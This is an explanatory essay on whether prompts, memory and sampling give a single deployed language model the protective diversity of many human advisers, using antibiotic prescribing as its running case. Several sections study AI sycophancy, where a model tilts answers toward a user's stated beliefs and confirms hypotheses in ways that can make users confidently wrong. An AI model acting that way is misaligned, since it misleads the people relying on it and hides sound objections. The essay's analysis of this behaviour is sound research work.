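# Whether Prompts, Memory and Sampling Make One AI Model as Varied as Many Practitioners

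## What can differ when one model answers everyone

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute how probable each possible next piece is, then adds one of them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train a model at great cost, then use a single set of trained weights (the numbers that determine how the program computes) to serve many users and products at once. A set of weights in use this way is called a deployed model.

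People ask AI models questions that they might otherwise take to a doctor, a lawyer or a well-informed friend. Human advisers differ in training and temperament, and some refuse a client more readily than others, so if a person has a wrong idea, the next adviser may correct it. A deployed model's answers also differ between products, between users and between two tries at the same question. It is not yet known whether these differences offer a similar chance of correction, and finding out requires knowing where they come from.

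### One question, three inputs

Suppose three people have each had a cough and a runny nose for five days, and each types, "Should I be taking an antibiotic for this?" The first uses a general chatbot app with its memory switched on, the second uses an online pharmacy's chat window, and the third uses a health assistant that their employer provides. All three products run on the same deployed model.

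The model receives a good deal more than the typed question. Before each reply, the product's software joins several texts into one long sequence, which Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, call the model context. It usually opens with the system prompt, the standing instructions of the operator, meaning the company or developer that built the product. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives developers a separate field for instructions that apply from the start of a conversation. Next may come a user profile, a short description of the person that the person wrote or that the software drew from earlier conversations. The current conversation follows, and the new question stands at the end. For the three people, the inputs might look like this (the contents are invented):

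| Part of the input | General chatbot | Online pharmacy | Employer's health assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Be warm and helpful; respect stated preferences | Discuss products in stock; pass prescription requests to a clinician | Give general information; mention the nurse line |
| Material about the user | Dislikes "wait and see" advice; believes an antibiotic cured last winter's cough | Past orders of throat lozenges | None |
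| Conversation so far | None | Two questions about cough syrup | A worry about missing more work |
| New question | Identical | Identical | Identical |

The model receives no other information about the three people. Its weights do not change between requests, and Hydari and Iqbal stress that under fixed numerical conditions, the same weights and input yield the same probabilities. So if the model is more likely to advise against the antibiotic in one column than in another, the reason is a difference in the table's wording.

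However, those words are of different kinds. The pharmacy's instructions reach all its customers, whatever they believe about antibiotics, so they make answers differ between deployments. The chatbot's note about last winter's cough records one user's belief, which bears directly on the question. If the note changes the answer, the answer differs from other people's in a way that follows that user's belief. The same kind of shift can happen without memory, because people also reveal what they hope to hear during a conversation, like the employee who worries about missing work.

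### From the input to an answer

Two people with word-for-word identical inputs can still get different answers, because the model's output at each step is a set of probabilities and the software usually draws from them at random. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a score, z, for how well that token would continue the text. The following formula, as Hydari and Iqbal give it in slightly fuller notation, turns the scores into probabilities:

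$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here p_i is the probability of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.

In a simplified example, a reply so far reads "For a cold, an antibiotic", and the only possible next tokens are "rarely", "might" and "will", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential is taken, which widens the gaps between the scores.

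| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rarely | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| might | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| will | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The software then generates a random number between 0 and 1. At the higher temperature, a number below 0.665 selects "rarely", a number from there up to 0.910 selects "might", and anything above that selects "will". The software adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes new scores for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Each complete answer is one draw. An unlikely token early on can therefore change the rest of the answer. After "might", for example, the sentence will probably go on to say when an antibiotic might help.

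Temperature changes how often the less likely tokens turn up, but it never changes how the tokens rank. "Rarely" remains the most likely token at every setting above zero. With fixed weights, only a different input can change the scores enough to put "might" first. The note about last winter's cough could in principle do this.

Developers often trim the list of candidates too. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a setting called top-p, which keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, and discards the rest. In the example at a temperature of 1, a threshold of 0.9 would keep "rarely" and "might" and discard "will". This removes odd and mistaken continuations, but it would also remove a sound one that the model gave a low probability.

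Developers have lost some control over these settings. Google Cloud lets them choose a temperature and recommends starting at 1.0. Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onward reject any temperature other than the default, and the company advises developers to steer the model through the prompt. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an error message from GPT-5 mini, which accepted only a temperature of 1. People using a chatbot app usually can't change the temperature, but they can get another draw by asking again.

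### Why answers can differ at temperature zero

A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so at that setting software always picks the highest-scoring token. Google Cloud warns that answers to identical inputs can still vary slightly, though in principle they should not. Anthropic also tells developers that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models.

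This happens because a computer rounds numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can affect the total. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines (2025), connects this to the way servers process many people's requests together in batches. When the size of the batch changes, the chips may add the same numbers in a different order, and the scores for any one request can shift in their last digits.

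Usually such a shift has no effect, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that when two tokens are almost tied as the most likely, it can change which one the model picks. Thinking Machines showed this by giving an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. The answers were identical for 102 tokens, through his date of birth. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, and most such differences are probably just as harmless, but they can matter more in models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in these models, small rounding differences in the early tokens can lead to different reasoning and eventually affect accuracy. Engineers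 can remove the effect by fixing the order of addition, though this makes the model somewhat slower.

When a model gives advice, it matters that neither random draws nor rounding depends on what the user wants. For example, the number of other people using a server at the same moment does not depend on whether a patient is hoping for an antibiotic.

### What the products keep about each user

Personalization means adjusting answers to the individual user. Its most far-reaching form is user memory, which is information the software saves from a person's earlier conversations and gives to the model in later ones.

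Memory comes in two main forms. In one, the software maintains a summary or notes about the user and adds them to new conversations. In the other, usually called retrieval, it stores old conversations, searches them when a new question makes them relevant, and copies what it finds into the input. A summary keeps only some of the information from earlier conversations, and it can affect answers on subjects far from those it came from. Retrieval is narrower, but it tends to bring back the user's own words on the subject of the question. For the chatbot user with the cough, a search would probably find last winter's conversation about antibiotics.

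The leading assistants now combine the two. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late October 2026, says that the current version of memory continually updates a broad summary of relevant context, while an older version keeps a list of items. Depending on the plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. It searches a person's history only when the context seems likely to improve the response. ChatGPT may list sources below a personalized answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may omit some of what shaped the answer.

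Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a system that saves notes by topic during a conversation, so that they are available in the next one. An older version, which some business customers still had in August 2026, rewrote a single summary every 24 hours. Paying users can also have Claude search their past chats. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* confirms that memory is on by default for individual subscribers. Topics such as health, religion and politics stay out of memory unless the user opts in, which excludes some of the beliefs that might most easily sway an answer. Anthropic describes no similar exclusion for searches of past chats.

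Google has been the most explicit about the purpose of personalization. When it announced memory from past chats in 2025, in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, it said it wanted an assistant that would respond to a person's prompt differently than it would to anyone else's. This memory was on by default. Google's *Personal Intelligence* also draws on a user's Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, if the user connects them. In July 2026 it was still in beta, and Google did not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria.

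Users can also shape answers deliberately by writing custom instructions, which are standing guidance for the model. These can state facts, such as "Remember that I don't own a car", or direct the content of future answers, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" (both examples are from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). A user could ask for harsh criticism or encouragement in the same way.

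ChatGPT also has a menu of personalities. In September 2026 OpenAI listed a default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Separate settings, which OpenAI calls characteristics, adjust traits such as warmth. According to OpenAI, a personality changes how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. However, OpenAI's sample answers suggest that a personality can also affect the judgment a user receives. When a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message, the default personality opens by calling the worry totally normal, whereas Candid opens with "Probably, yeah", which gives the user a different impression of whether the worry is justified.

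All three companies let users avoid personalization. ChatGPT has a temporary chat that the user can set to ignore memories and custom instructions, and Claude has incognito chats. Google has been introducing a switch for single conversations and an option to regenerate an answer without personalization. A user could use that option to compare the two answers, but it is most useful to someone who already suspects that the personalized answer was too agreeable.

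### The patient who wants an antibiotic

The case of a patient who has a cold and wants an antibiotic helps show what it would mean for this variation to protect someone. Viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria, so the drug would expose the patient to side effects for no benefit. The doctor knows this, but also knows that a refusal will take several minutes to explain, and that the patient may rate the visit afterwards and may go elsewhere next time. The doctor is under approval pressure, the incentive to give people what they will rate highly, whether or not it is good for them. A company that trains a model on its users' ratings creates the same kind of incentive.

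Approval pressure is part of the doctor's situation, and the doctor may well resist it. Sycophancy is a way of giving in to it, by agreeing with or flattering someone when correction or doubt is called for. The doctor who writes the prescription and remarks on how sensible it was to come in has done both. Agreement alone does not show sycophancy, because the same prescription would be good medicine if the patient had bacterial pneumonia. One has to know the right answer before calling a "yes" sycophantic.

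Suppose the patient can see several doctors. If some of them would refuse to prescribe the drug, the patient has a fair chance of coming across one who explains why it will not help. Protective diversity means differences among advisers that give a mistaken client a real chance of meeting one who disagrees. Many differences among doctors do not qualify. Three doctors may have very different bedside manners, but they offer no protection if they all write the prescription. Strict doctors also do not help a patient who chooses one recommended by a friend for never making a fuss. Even a patient who does hear an objection may ignore it and try another doctor.

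The more hopeful of two rival views is that prompts, memory and sampling restore the protection that the town of doctors offers and that seems to disappear when everyone consults the same weights. Operators have different aims and legal worries, and a pharmacy that passes prescription requests to a clinician has a check that the general chatbot lacks. A second sampled answer may include a doubt that the first left out. Memory could also help, for example by supplying a record of a bad reaction to an earlier antibiotic or a standing request for blunt advice.

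The opposing view is that much of the variation comes from the model agreeing with each user. If training under approval pressure has left the model with a general tendency to please, memory supplies the information most useful for pleasing a particular person, which is what that person thinks. A user who credits an antibiotic with their recovery last winter would get a sympathetic discussion of when antibiotics are worth trying, while a user who distrusts medication would get a firm warning against a drug they were never going to take. This is user-aligned variation, meaning differences between users' answers that follow what each user already believes or wants. The answers could then vary as widely as the opinions of a hundred doctors without any user hearing an objection to their own mistake.

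Both views predict that the three people with coughs will get different answers, so measuring the amount of variety can't show which is right. On the hopeful view, a mistaken user should run into disagreement reasonably often across products and repeated tries, even when the model has information about what that user believes, whereas on the opposing view disagreement should become rarer as the model gets more of that information. A formal test of protective variation has to make this contrast exact. The result may also differ from one source of variation to another, since an operator's instructions could protect people whom memory does not, and much depends on what real system prompts and memories contain.

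## Theory: which kinds of variation protect people

People can use several opinions by combining them, as a homeowner does when averaging three builders' estimates, or by listening for one objection serious enough to make them think again. Neither method corrects a mistake that all the advisers share. The theory of combining opinions is older than the theory of listening for objections, and it provides a way to measure how much a crowd of similar advisers is worth.

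### How many opinions a crowd contains

Suppose someone puts a question with a numerical answer to N advisers and takes the average. Each answer misses the truth by some error. Across many questions, these errors have a variance σ², which measures how widely they scatter, and any two advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the N errors added together has one term for each adviser and one for each ordered pair of advisers:

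$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{sum}) = N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2$$

The average is the sum divided by N, so its variance is this expression divided by N²:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Independent advisers have a ρ of 0, which makes the variance of their average σ²/N. The effective number of opinions, N_eff, is the number of independent advisers whose average would vary exactly as much as that of the N correlated ones. Setting σ²/N_eff equal to the expression above gives:

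$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

When ρ is positive, N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. For it to do so, Nρ would have to be larger than 1 − ρ + Nρ, which requires a ρ above 1, and no correlation is that high. The ceiling can be very low:

| Error correlation ρ | N_eff of 3 answers | N_eff of 10 answers | N_eff of 100 answers | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
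| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

Repeated draws from a model are correlated across questions, even though the random numbers behind one draw have no effect on the next. A model is more error-prone on some questions than on others, so a wrong first draw suggests that the question is one the model tends to get wrong, and that the second draw will probably be wrong too. Different models can share errors in the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average ρ of 0.21 among ten AI judges (five models, each with two styles of prompt), which means the ten provided about as much evidence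 as 3.5 independent judges.

For yes-or-no questions, the classic result is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It assumes that each voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). Under these conditions, the chance that a majority vote is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 3 people is right 65% of the time, and one among 101 people is right about 98% of the time.

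Correlated errors take most of this away. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates a correlated vote by treating it as an independent vote with N_eff voters:

$$P(\text{majority correct}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{p-\tfrac12}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N_{\text{eff}}}}\right)$$

Here p is each voter's chance of being right and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p is 0.6 and ρ is 0.2, the 101 voters have an N_eff of 4.8. Their majority is right only about 67% of the time, and adding a thousand more voters would barely raise that percentage.

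This can happen even when voters don't influence one another. Three doctors who never speak can all be misled by the same test result, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and a noisy room among the common causes of correlated votes. It also describes a tension that matters for advice. Voters may well be independent once the common causes are held fixed, but when those causes mislead, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter is right only 40% of the time on a misleading case, a majority of 101 voters is right about 2% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore proved a more modest theorem, in which large crowds remain fallible but still do better than small groups.

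N_eff does not measure bias that all advisers share. If they all overstate every figure by ten points, their errors may be uncorrelated, because correlation measures only how errors move together, but their average is still ten points too high. Hossain and colleagues also warn that N_eff does not predict how often a majority will be right. Errors shared by most judges can affect a vote quite differently from errors concentrated in a small group, and in the second case the measured correlation can even fall while the majority gets worse.

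### Errors that follow the person asking

So far, nothing in the theory depends on who asks the question. To bring the user in, one can write an answer as a sum:

$$\text{answer} = \text{truth} + \text{shared error} + \gamma\,(\text{user's belief} - \text{truth}) + \text{chance}$$

The shared error is the same in every draw, while the chance error varies between draws and averages to zero. The number γ measures how far the answer moves towards the user's belief. At γ = 0 the belief has no effect, and at γ = 1 the model repeats the belief, plus the other errors. An operator's instructions could change either the shared error or γ, so both may differ between products that run on the same weights.

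An invented example shows why γ matters. Three patients ask how likely an operation is to relieve their knee pain. The true chance is 50% for each of them, but one believes it is 30%, one 50% and one 70%. They consult a deployed model with a γ of 0.5 and, for simplicity, no shared error or random variation. They could also go to three practitioners who hold different opinions of the operation and who each give every patient the same figure.

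| Patient's belief | The model's answer | Practitioner A | Practitioner B | Practitioner C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 70 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

The model and the practitioners both give 40%, 50% and 60%, so a researcher who collected one answer from each patient and looked only at the spread could not tell them apart. But only the practitioners offer an independent check to the patient who believes the chance of relief is 70%. Suppose the operation is worth its risks only if that chance is above 55%. The model tells this patient 60% however often they ask, and they go ahead. If they see a practitioner chosen at random instead, they have a two-in-three chance of hearing a figure below 55%, and if they also see a second practitioner, they are certain to hear one.

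Fixed differences of opinion help people who are mistaken, but they can also mislead people who are right. A patient who was right all along hears the correct figure, 50%, from the model but a wrong figure from two of the three practitioners. The value of these differences therefore depends on how many users arrive with a wrong belief and how harmful their mistakes are.

A γ of 0.5 still gives a partial correction, since the model's 60% is closer to the truth than the patient's 70%. If the patient adopted each new figure and told the model so, the next answers would be 55% and 52.5%, and the error would soon be negligible. This depends on the patient giving up the old belief each time and on the input reflecting the change. If user memory still recorded 70%, the answer would stay at 60%, and a patient who took 60% as rough confirmation of 70% would never adopt the new figure.

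For a single user, the γ term behaves like shared error because it is the same in every draw, so averaging does not remove it. Across many users it can vanish, because people who believe too much and people who believe too little cancel out. The pooled answers of a thousand users could therefore be accurate on average even if every mistaken user got a tilted answer. An experiment to measure this tilt has to hold the question fixed and change only the stated belief.

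Even then, some shift toward the patient's view may be justified. A patient who believes in an operation because it worked on their other knee has given the doctor useful evidence. Sycophancy is shifting further than the evidence justifies, and it is clearest when the patient gives no reasons for the belief.

Economists had a theory of γ long before chatbots. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that when a firm rewards workers on a supervisor's subjective judgment, the workers have an incentive to conform to the supervisor's opinion. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, explains the mechanism. A boss who wants to know some quantity has a rough estimate of it, and an employee can work to get a better one. If nobody will learn the true value, the boss can judge the employee's report only by how close it comes to the boss's own estimate, so the employee benefits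 from shading the report toward that estimate. A user who rates an answer about their knee is in much the same position as the boss. Prendergast found that firms may do best to give up incentive pay altogether to keep their workers honest.

Answers that follow the user's belief can also make the user more certain. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a perfectly rational person who forms a hypothesis from initial evidence and tells a chatbot about it. If the chatbot ignored the hypothesis and gave examples of how the world works, the person's beliefs would move towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead gives examples that would be likely if the hypothesis were true. The person mistakes these for independent evidence and grows surer with each one, although they contain no information the person didn't already have. *Sycophantic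 Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a similar conversation, in which the chatbot picks whichever report will most raise the user's confidence in the view they have just stated. A user who does not suspect this can become almost certain of something false.

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people, who had to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. The first set was 2, 4, 6, and the rule was that all the numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave the participant another set. When the sets came from a random list prepared in advance, 29.5% of participants found the rule, compared with 5.9% when the chatbot behaved as it ordinarily does. The rate was 14.1% with sets chosen to contradict the participant's guess, which was not significantly higher than the 8.4% with sets chosen to confirm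 it. Participants therefore did best with evidence chosen independently of their guesses, and much less well with evidence chosen to contradict them. However, results from a number puzzle may not carry over to medical advice, and more people dropped out before the final confidence rating in the random condition than in any other.

### Giving way in the same cases

Much advice is a yes or a no, and the danger then is that every adviser will agree to the same mistaken request. In a second invented example, a patient asks for a drug they should not have, and an adviser yields by agreeing to it. Independent advisers each yield with a probability of 0.6. A deployed model also yields 60% of the time on average, but its probability of yielding is 0.98 in 60% of cases and 0.03 in the other 40% (0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.6).

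Three independent advisers all yield with a probability of 0.6³, or 21.6%. Three draws from the model all yield with a probability of 0.6 × 0.98³ + 0.4 × 0.03³, or about 56%.

| Chance that the patient hears only agreement | Independent advisers | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| In one consultation | 60% | 60% |
| In three consultations | 22% | 56% |
| In ten consultations | 0.6% | 49% |

A test that asked each question once would rate the model and the advisers as equally compliant. The difference appears only when questions are repeated, because the model's refusals are concentrated in the same cases. If the model nearly always yields on 67% of cases instead of 60%, the chance of three agreements in a row rises to about 63%. The model's average compliance also rises to 67%, but three independent advisers with that average would all yield only 30% of the time.

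The formula for N_eff fits this example well. When draws are independent within each case, the correlation between them, ρ, is the variance of the yielding probability across cases divided by its largest possible value, here 0.6 × 0.4. This gives a ρ of about 0.90. Three consultations with the model are therefore equivalent to 1.07 independent opinions, and more consultations cannot raise that number above about 1.1.

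The independent advisers can each be completely predictable. Suppose that in a large town, 60% of doctors always prescribe the drug and 40% never do. Three doctors picked at random will all prescribe it 21.6% of the time, the same as if each had tossed a weighted coin. The differences between doctors protect the patient. Someone who picked one doctor at random and went back three times would have a 60% chance of getting the drug every time. That is close to the model's 56%, so asking a model with this pattern again is a little like returning to the same doctor.

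Real doctors fall somewhere between these extremes, since they attend similar medical schools and read the same guidelines. They would also agree more in some kinds of case than in others, and a fair comparison has to allow for that.

### Asking until the answer is yes

Although chance differences between draws do not depend on what the user wants, the user can make them harmful by choosing when to stop. Suppose a model agrees with a bad plan in only 20% of draws, and the user keeps regenerating the answer until one agrees. If each draw agrees with probability p, the chance of at least one agreement in k draws is:

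$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With a p of 0.2 and five draws, this comes to 67%. This user therefore gets agreement about two times out of three from a model that objects to four out of five single draws.

The same arithmetic can work in the user's favor. Suppose instead that 80% of the model's sampled answers are agreeable and the other 20% contain a sound objection. A user who decides beforehand to read five answers will see the objection 67% of the time. With the same model and the same randomness, a user who stops at the first agreeable answer will see it only 20% of the time, because the first answer is usually agreeable.

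People can shop among practitioners too. *When Antibiotics Are Refused*, an interview study in Jordan, quotes a 27-year-old woman who said a pharmacist had refused her an antibiotic because she had no prescription. She was convinced that the drug had helped her before, so she went to another pharmacy near her home, which supplied it. Companies also shop among auditors. The American Accounting Association describes a study of distressed US firms in which most shopped for a favorable audit opinion, which benefited their managers at the expense of investors.

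The formula is the same for pharmacies and chatbots, but k is usually smaller for pharmacies because another visit takes time and often money, whereas another draw from a chatbot takes a few seconds. At a p of 0.2, someone who gives up after two visits succeeds 36% of the time. A refusal in person may also end the search. When asked to imagine being refused, a young man in the Jordanian study thought he would wait if the pharmacist explained the decision and gave him something for the symptoms, though he might try elsewhere if the fever continued.

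Independence also has a weakness when people shop for the answer they want. In the example of the drug that the patient should not have, a determined shopper who consults three independent advisers has a 94% chance of finding at least one who yields. With the uneven model the chance is 63%, because in 40% of cases the model refuses almost every time. Independent differences protect people who will listen to an objection, but a consistent refusal better protects those who will not. A single deployed model could supply that protection more reliably than a town of doctors, if it refuses in the right cases.

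### When everyone uses the better algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that even if a shared model is better than the average practitioner, using it does not guarantee that everyone gains, correlated errors or not. Monoculture here means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, as farmers might all plant the same crop.

In their model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. When both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second. If it used its own evaluator instead, it would choose from the remaining candidates based on an independent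 ranking.

The result needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's top candidate must be better, on average, than its runner-up. Second, a firm that chooses after its rival must do better when the rival used a less accurate ranking, which leaves better candidates available. Under these conditions, however good the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever its rival does. Yet the two hires would be better in total if both firms kept their human evaluators.

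The proof starts from an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it expects the same result from the algorithm as from its own human evaluator. If both firms use the algorithm, one can therefore go back to its human evaluator with no change in its expected result. If the rival then goes back too, the first firm's result improves because it faces weaker competition. The same is true for the rival, so both firms would do better with human evaluators. A slightly more accurate algorithm gives each firm a reason to adopt it, but both still do worse than they would with human evaluators.

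The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated were small. In one case with three candidates, the firms lost about 4%. In another, with three firms, each got a value of 0.551 with the algorithm and would have got 0.552 with human evaluators. Under Plackett–Luce, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under some other assumptions a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later showed that, for any number of firms choosing their sources of advice selfishly, the candidates they hire are worth at least half as much in total as under the best possible arrangement. This holds only if every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one; otherwise, the loss can be unlimited.

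Raghavan has since taken a milder view of monoculture, arguing with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that it is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They point out that human evaluators also share errors, such as overrating attractive candidates, and show that a single algorithm can combine many independent assessments and apply the result everywhere. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, such an algorithm hired the best people, separate algorithms did nearly as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. An AI adviser could in principle combine assessments this way, but they would need to be independent, and many draws from one set of weights may provide very few that are.

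Critics worry that a shared hiring algorithm will reject the same person everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without work whether or not firms share an algorithm. They grant that if each firm hired everyone above a set score, people would have a better chance of a job when firms used different algorithms, but they object that this amounts to imagining more jobs. Their argument is weaker for advice, because good advice is not scarce in this sense. One patient's correction does not use up another's, so varied advisers can reduce the number of people whom nobody corrects. The loss that Kleinberg and Raghavan found does not carry over directly either, because patients do not compete for advice the way firms compete for a candidate, but the value of a fresh look does carry over.

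### Errors that another try can fix

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study a case closer to seeking a second opinion, in which a person applies to several lenders and needs only one of them to judge the application correctly. A developer trains k models on a single dataset, one for each lender. A conjunctive error occurs when all k models misjudge the same person. If a single training run produces a model that misjudges this person with probability q, then k models trained on k separate datasets all do so with probability q to the power k. For three models and a q of 0.1, that is one in a thousand. If the models share one dataset, the probability can be as high as q.

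How high it is depends on where the errors come from. Training involves random choices, and a number called a seed determines them. Sometimes most seeds would give the right result with the given dataset, so training again with a new seed is likely to help. When the data cause the errors, nearly every seed fails.

Cohen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the amount of data needed to reduce errors that come from the data. Suppose that one applicant in a thousand belongs to an unusual group whose members deserve a loan, and that the models can learn this only from examples. A random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing no one from the group, in which case all the models may reject its members, however many models there are. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. To reduce the conjunctive error for such a person to a small level c, a developer may need to enlarge the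 dataset by a factor proportional to log(1/c). Better training methods cannot remove this requirement.

Their positive result uses a property called replicability. A training method is replicable if, with the seed fixed, two different datasets from the same source almost always lead to the same result. It seems strange that such stability should produce useful variety. But if the choice of dataset hardly matters, most of the remaining error must come from the seed, and a new seed offers a fresh chance. Let r be the largest probability that two datasets lead to different predictions for the person under the same seed. If q is below one half, then for a share of at least 1 − √r of possible datasets, the conjunctive error is at most:

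$$(2q+\sqrt{r})^k$$

With q = 0.1, r = 0.01 and five models, this is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. The condition on q is essential because a replicable method that is usually wrong about someone will reliably be wrong about them. Replicability also requires a lot of data, so developers who don't need replicability for other reasons usually do better to split their data and train each model on a separate part.

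These theorems concern randomness in training. Each of the k models has a new set of weights, whereas a user who asks a deployed model again gets another sample from the same weights. The results therefore apply to sampled answers only by analogy, with the weights and the input in place of the dataset and the random numbers used in sampling in place of the seed. An error caused by an unlucky token can disappear in the next sample, while one caused by the weights, or by a note in user memory, will tend to return. No theorem guarantees that sampling has anything like the stability that replicability provides, so only experiments can show what share of a model's errors is of each kind.

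Cohen and colleagues also consider a case that does come close to real products, in which developers build models separately on the same pretrained model. Suppose the shared model's probability of error on a given case depends on how its own training went. Then the average of the kth power of that probability is at least as large as the kth power of its average. The same inequality produced the gap between 56% and 21.6% in the example of the uneven model. They conclude that later training alone cannot, in general, repair a blind spot in the shared model. Operators who rely on a system prompt change even less of the model, though the theory sets no limit on how much their instructions might help.

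## Observation of human practitioners: how much doctors differ under pressure to please

Respiratory infections are a good case for studying how human advisers act under pressure to please, because most are viral but many patients still expect an antibiotic. Health companies also record what each doctor prescribed and how patients rated the visit, so researchers can see how much doctors differ and whether patients benefit from the differences.

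### Whether patients reward a prescription

In 2018 Kathryn Martinez and colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic published a study of 8,437 telemedicine visits for respiratory infections, all through one company that serves the public directly. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors, most of the 85 doctors were family physicians trained in the United States, and 66% of visits ended with an antibiotic prescription. The doctors' adjusted prescribing rates ran from 19% to 90%. Those who prescribed more tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.41. Prescribing therefore accounts statistically for about a sixth of the variation in ratings. The physician Paul Sax points out in his NEJM commentary, *Outpatient Antibiotic Prescribing Boosts Patient Satisfaction Scores, Rewarding Bad Medical Practice* (2018), that no doctor in the lower half of prescribers got above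 the 75th percentile for satisfaction. Almost all the doctors above the 90th percentile prescribed antibiotics more than 75% of the time.

The link was weaker at Included Health, a telemedicine practice that trains its doctors in when antibiotics help and how to talk to patients about them. Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, examined 68,607 visits there with 298 doctors and nurse practitioners. Patients rated 47,695 of the visits, and only 14.8% of the rated visits ended with an antibiotic. Patients gave five stars to 97.7% of visits that ended with an antibiotic, 95.6% of those that ended with some other drug, such as a cough medicine, and 92.4% of those that ended with no prescription. After adjustment, the odds of five stars (the chance of getting them divided by the chance of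 not getting them) were 2.56 times as high with an antibiotic as with no prescription. Kambam and colleagues question whether such a small difference in percentages means much.

A survey of US veterans did not find this difference in satisfaction. In *Association of antibiotics with veteran visit satisfaction and antibiotic expectations*, Staub, Pellegrino and colleagues (2022) asked 432 patients of 18 clinics about an earlier visit for a respiratory infection. On a scale from 18 to 90, those who had received an antibiotic averaged 67.7 and those who had not averaged 66.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

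Differences in design can explain much of this disagreement. Martinez and colleagues compared doctors, while the other two teams compared visits or patients. When nearly everyone gives five stars, a few percentage points can move a doctor a long way in a ranking. Based on the Included Health averages, 2.3% of patients would give less than five stars to a doctor who always prescribed an antibiotic, while 7.6%, about three times as many, would do so for a doctor who prescribed nothing. Advisory Board (2018), a health-care research company, quotes Martinez and colleagues as saying that physicians are usually judged by their percentile, so even small differences may put pressure on a doctor.

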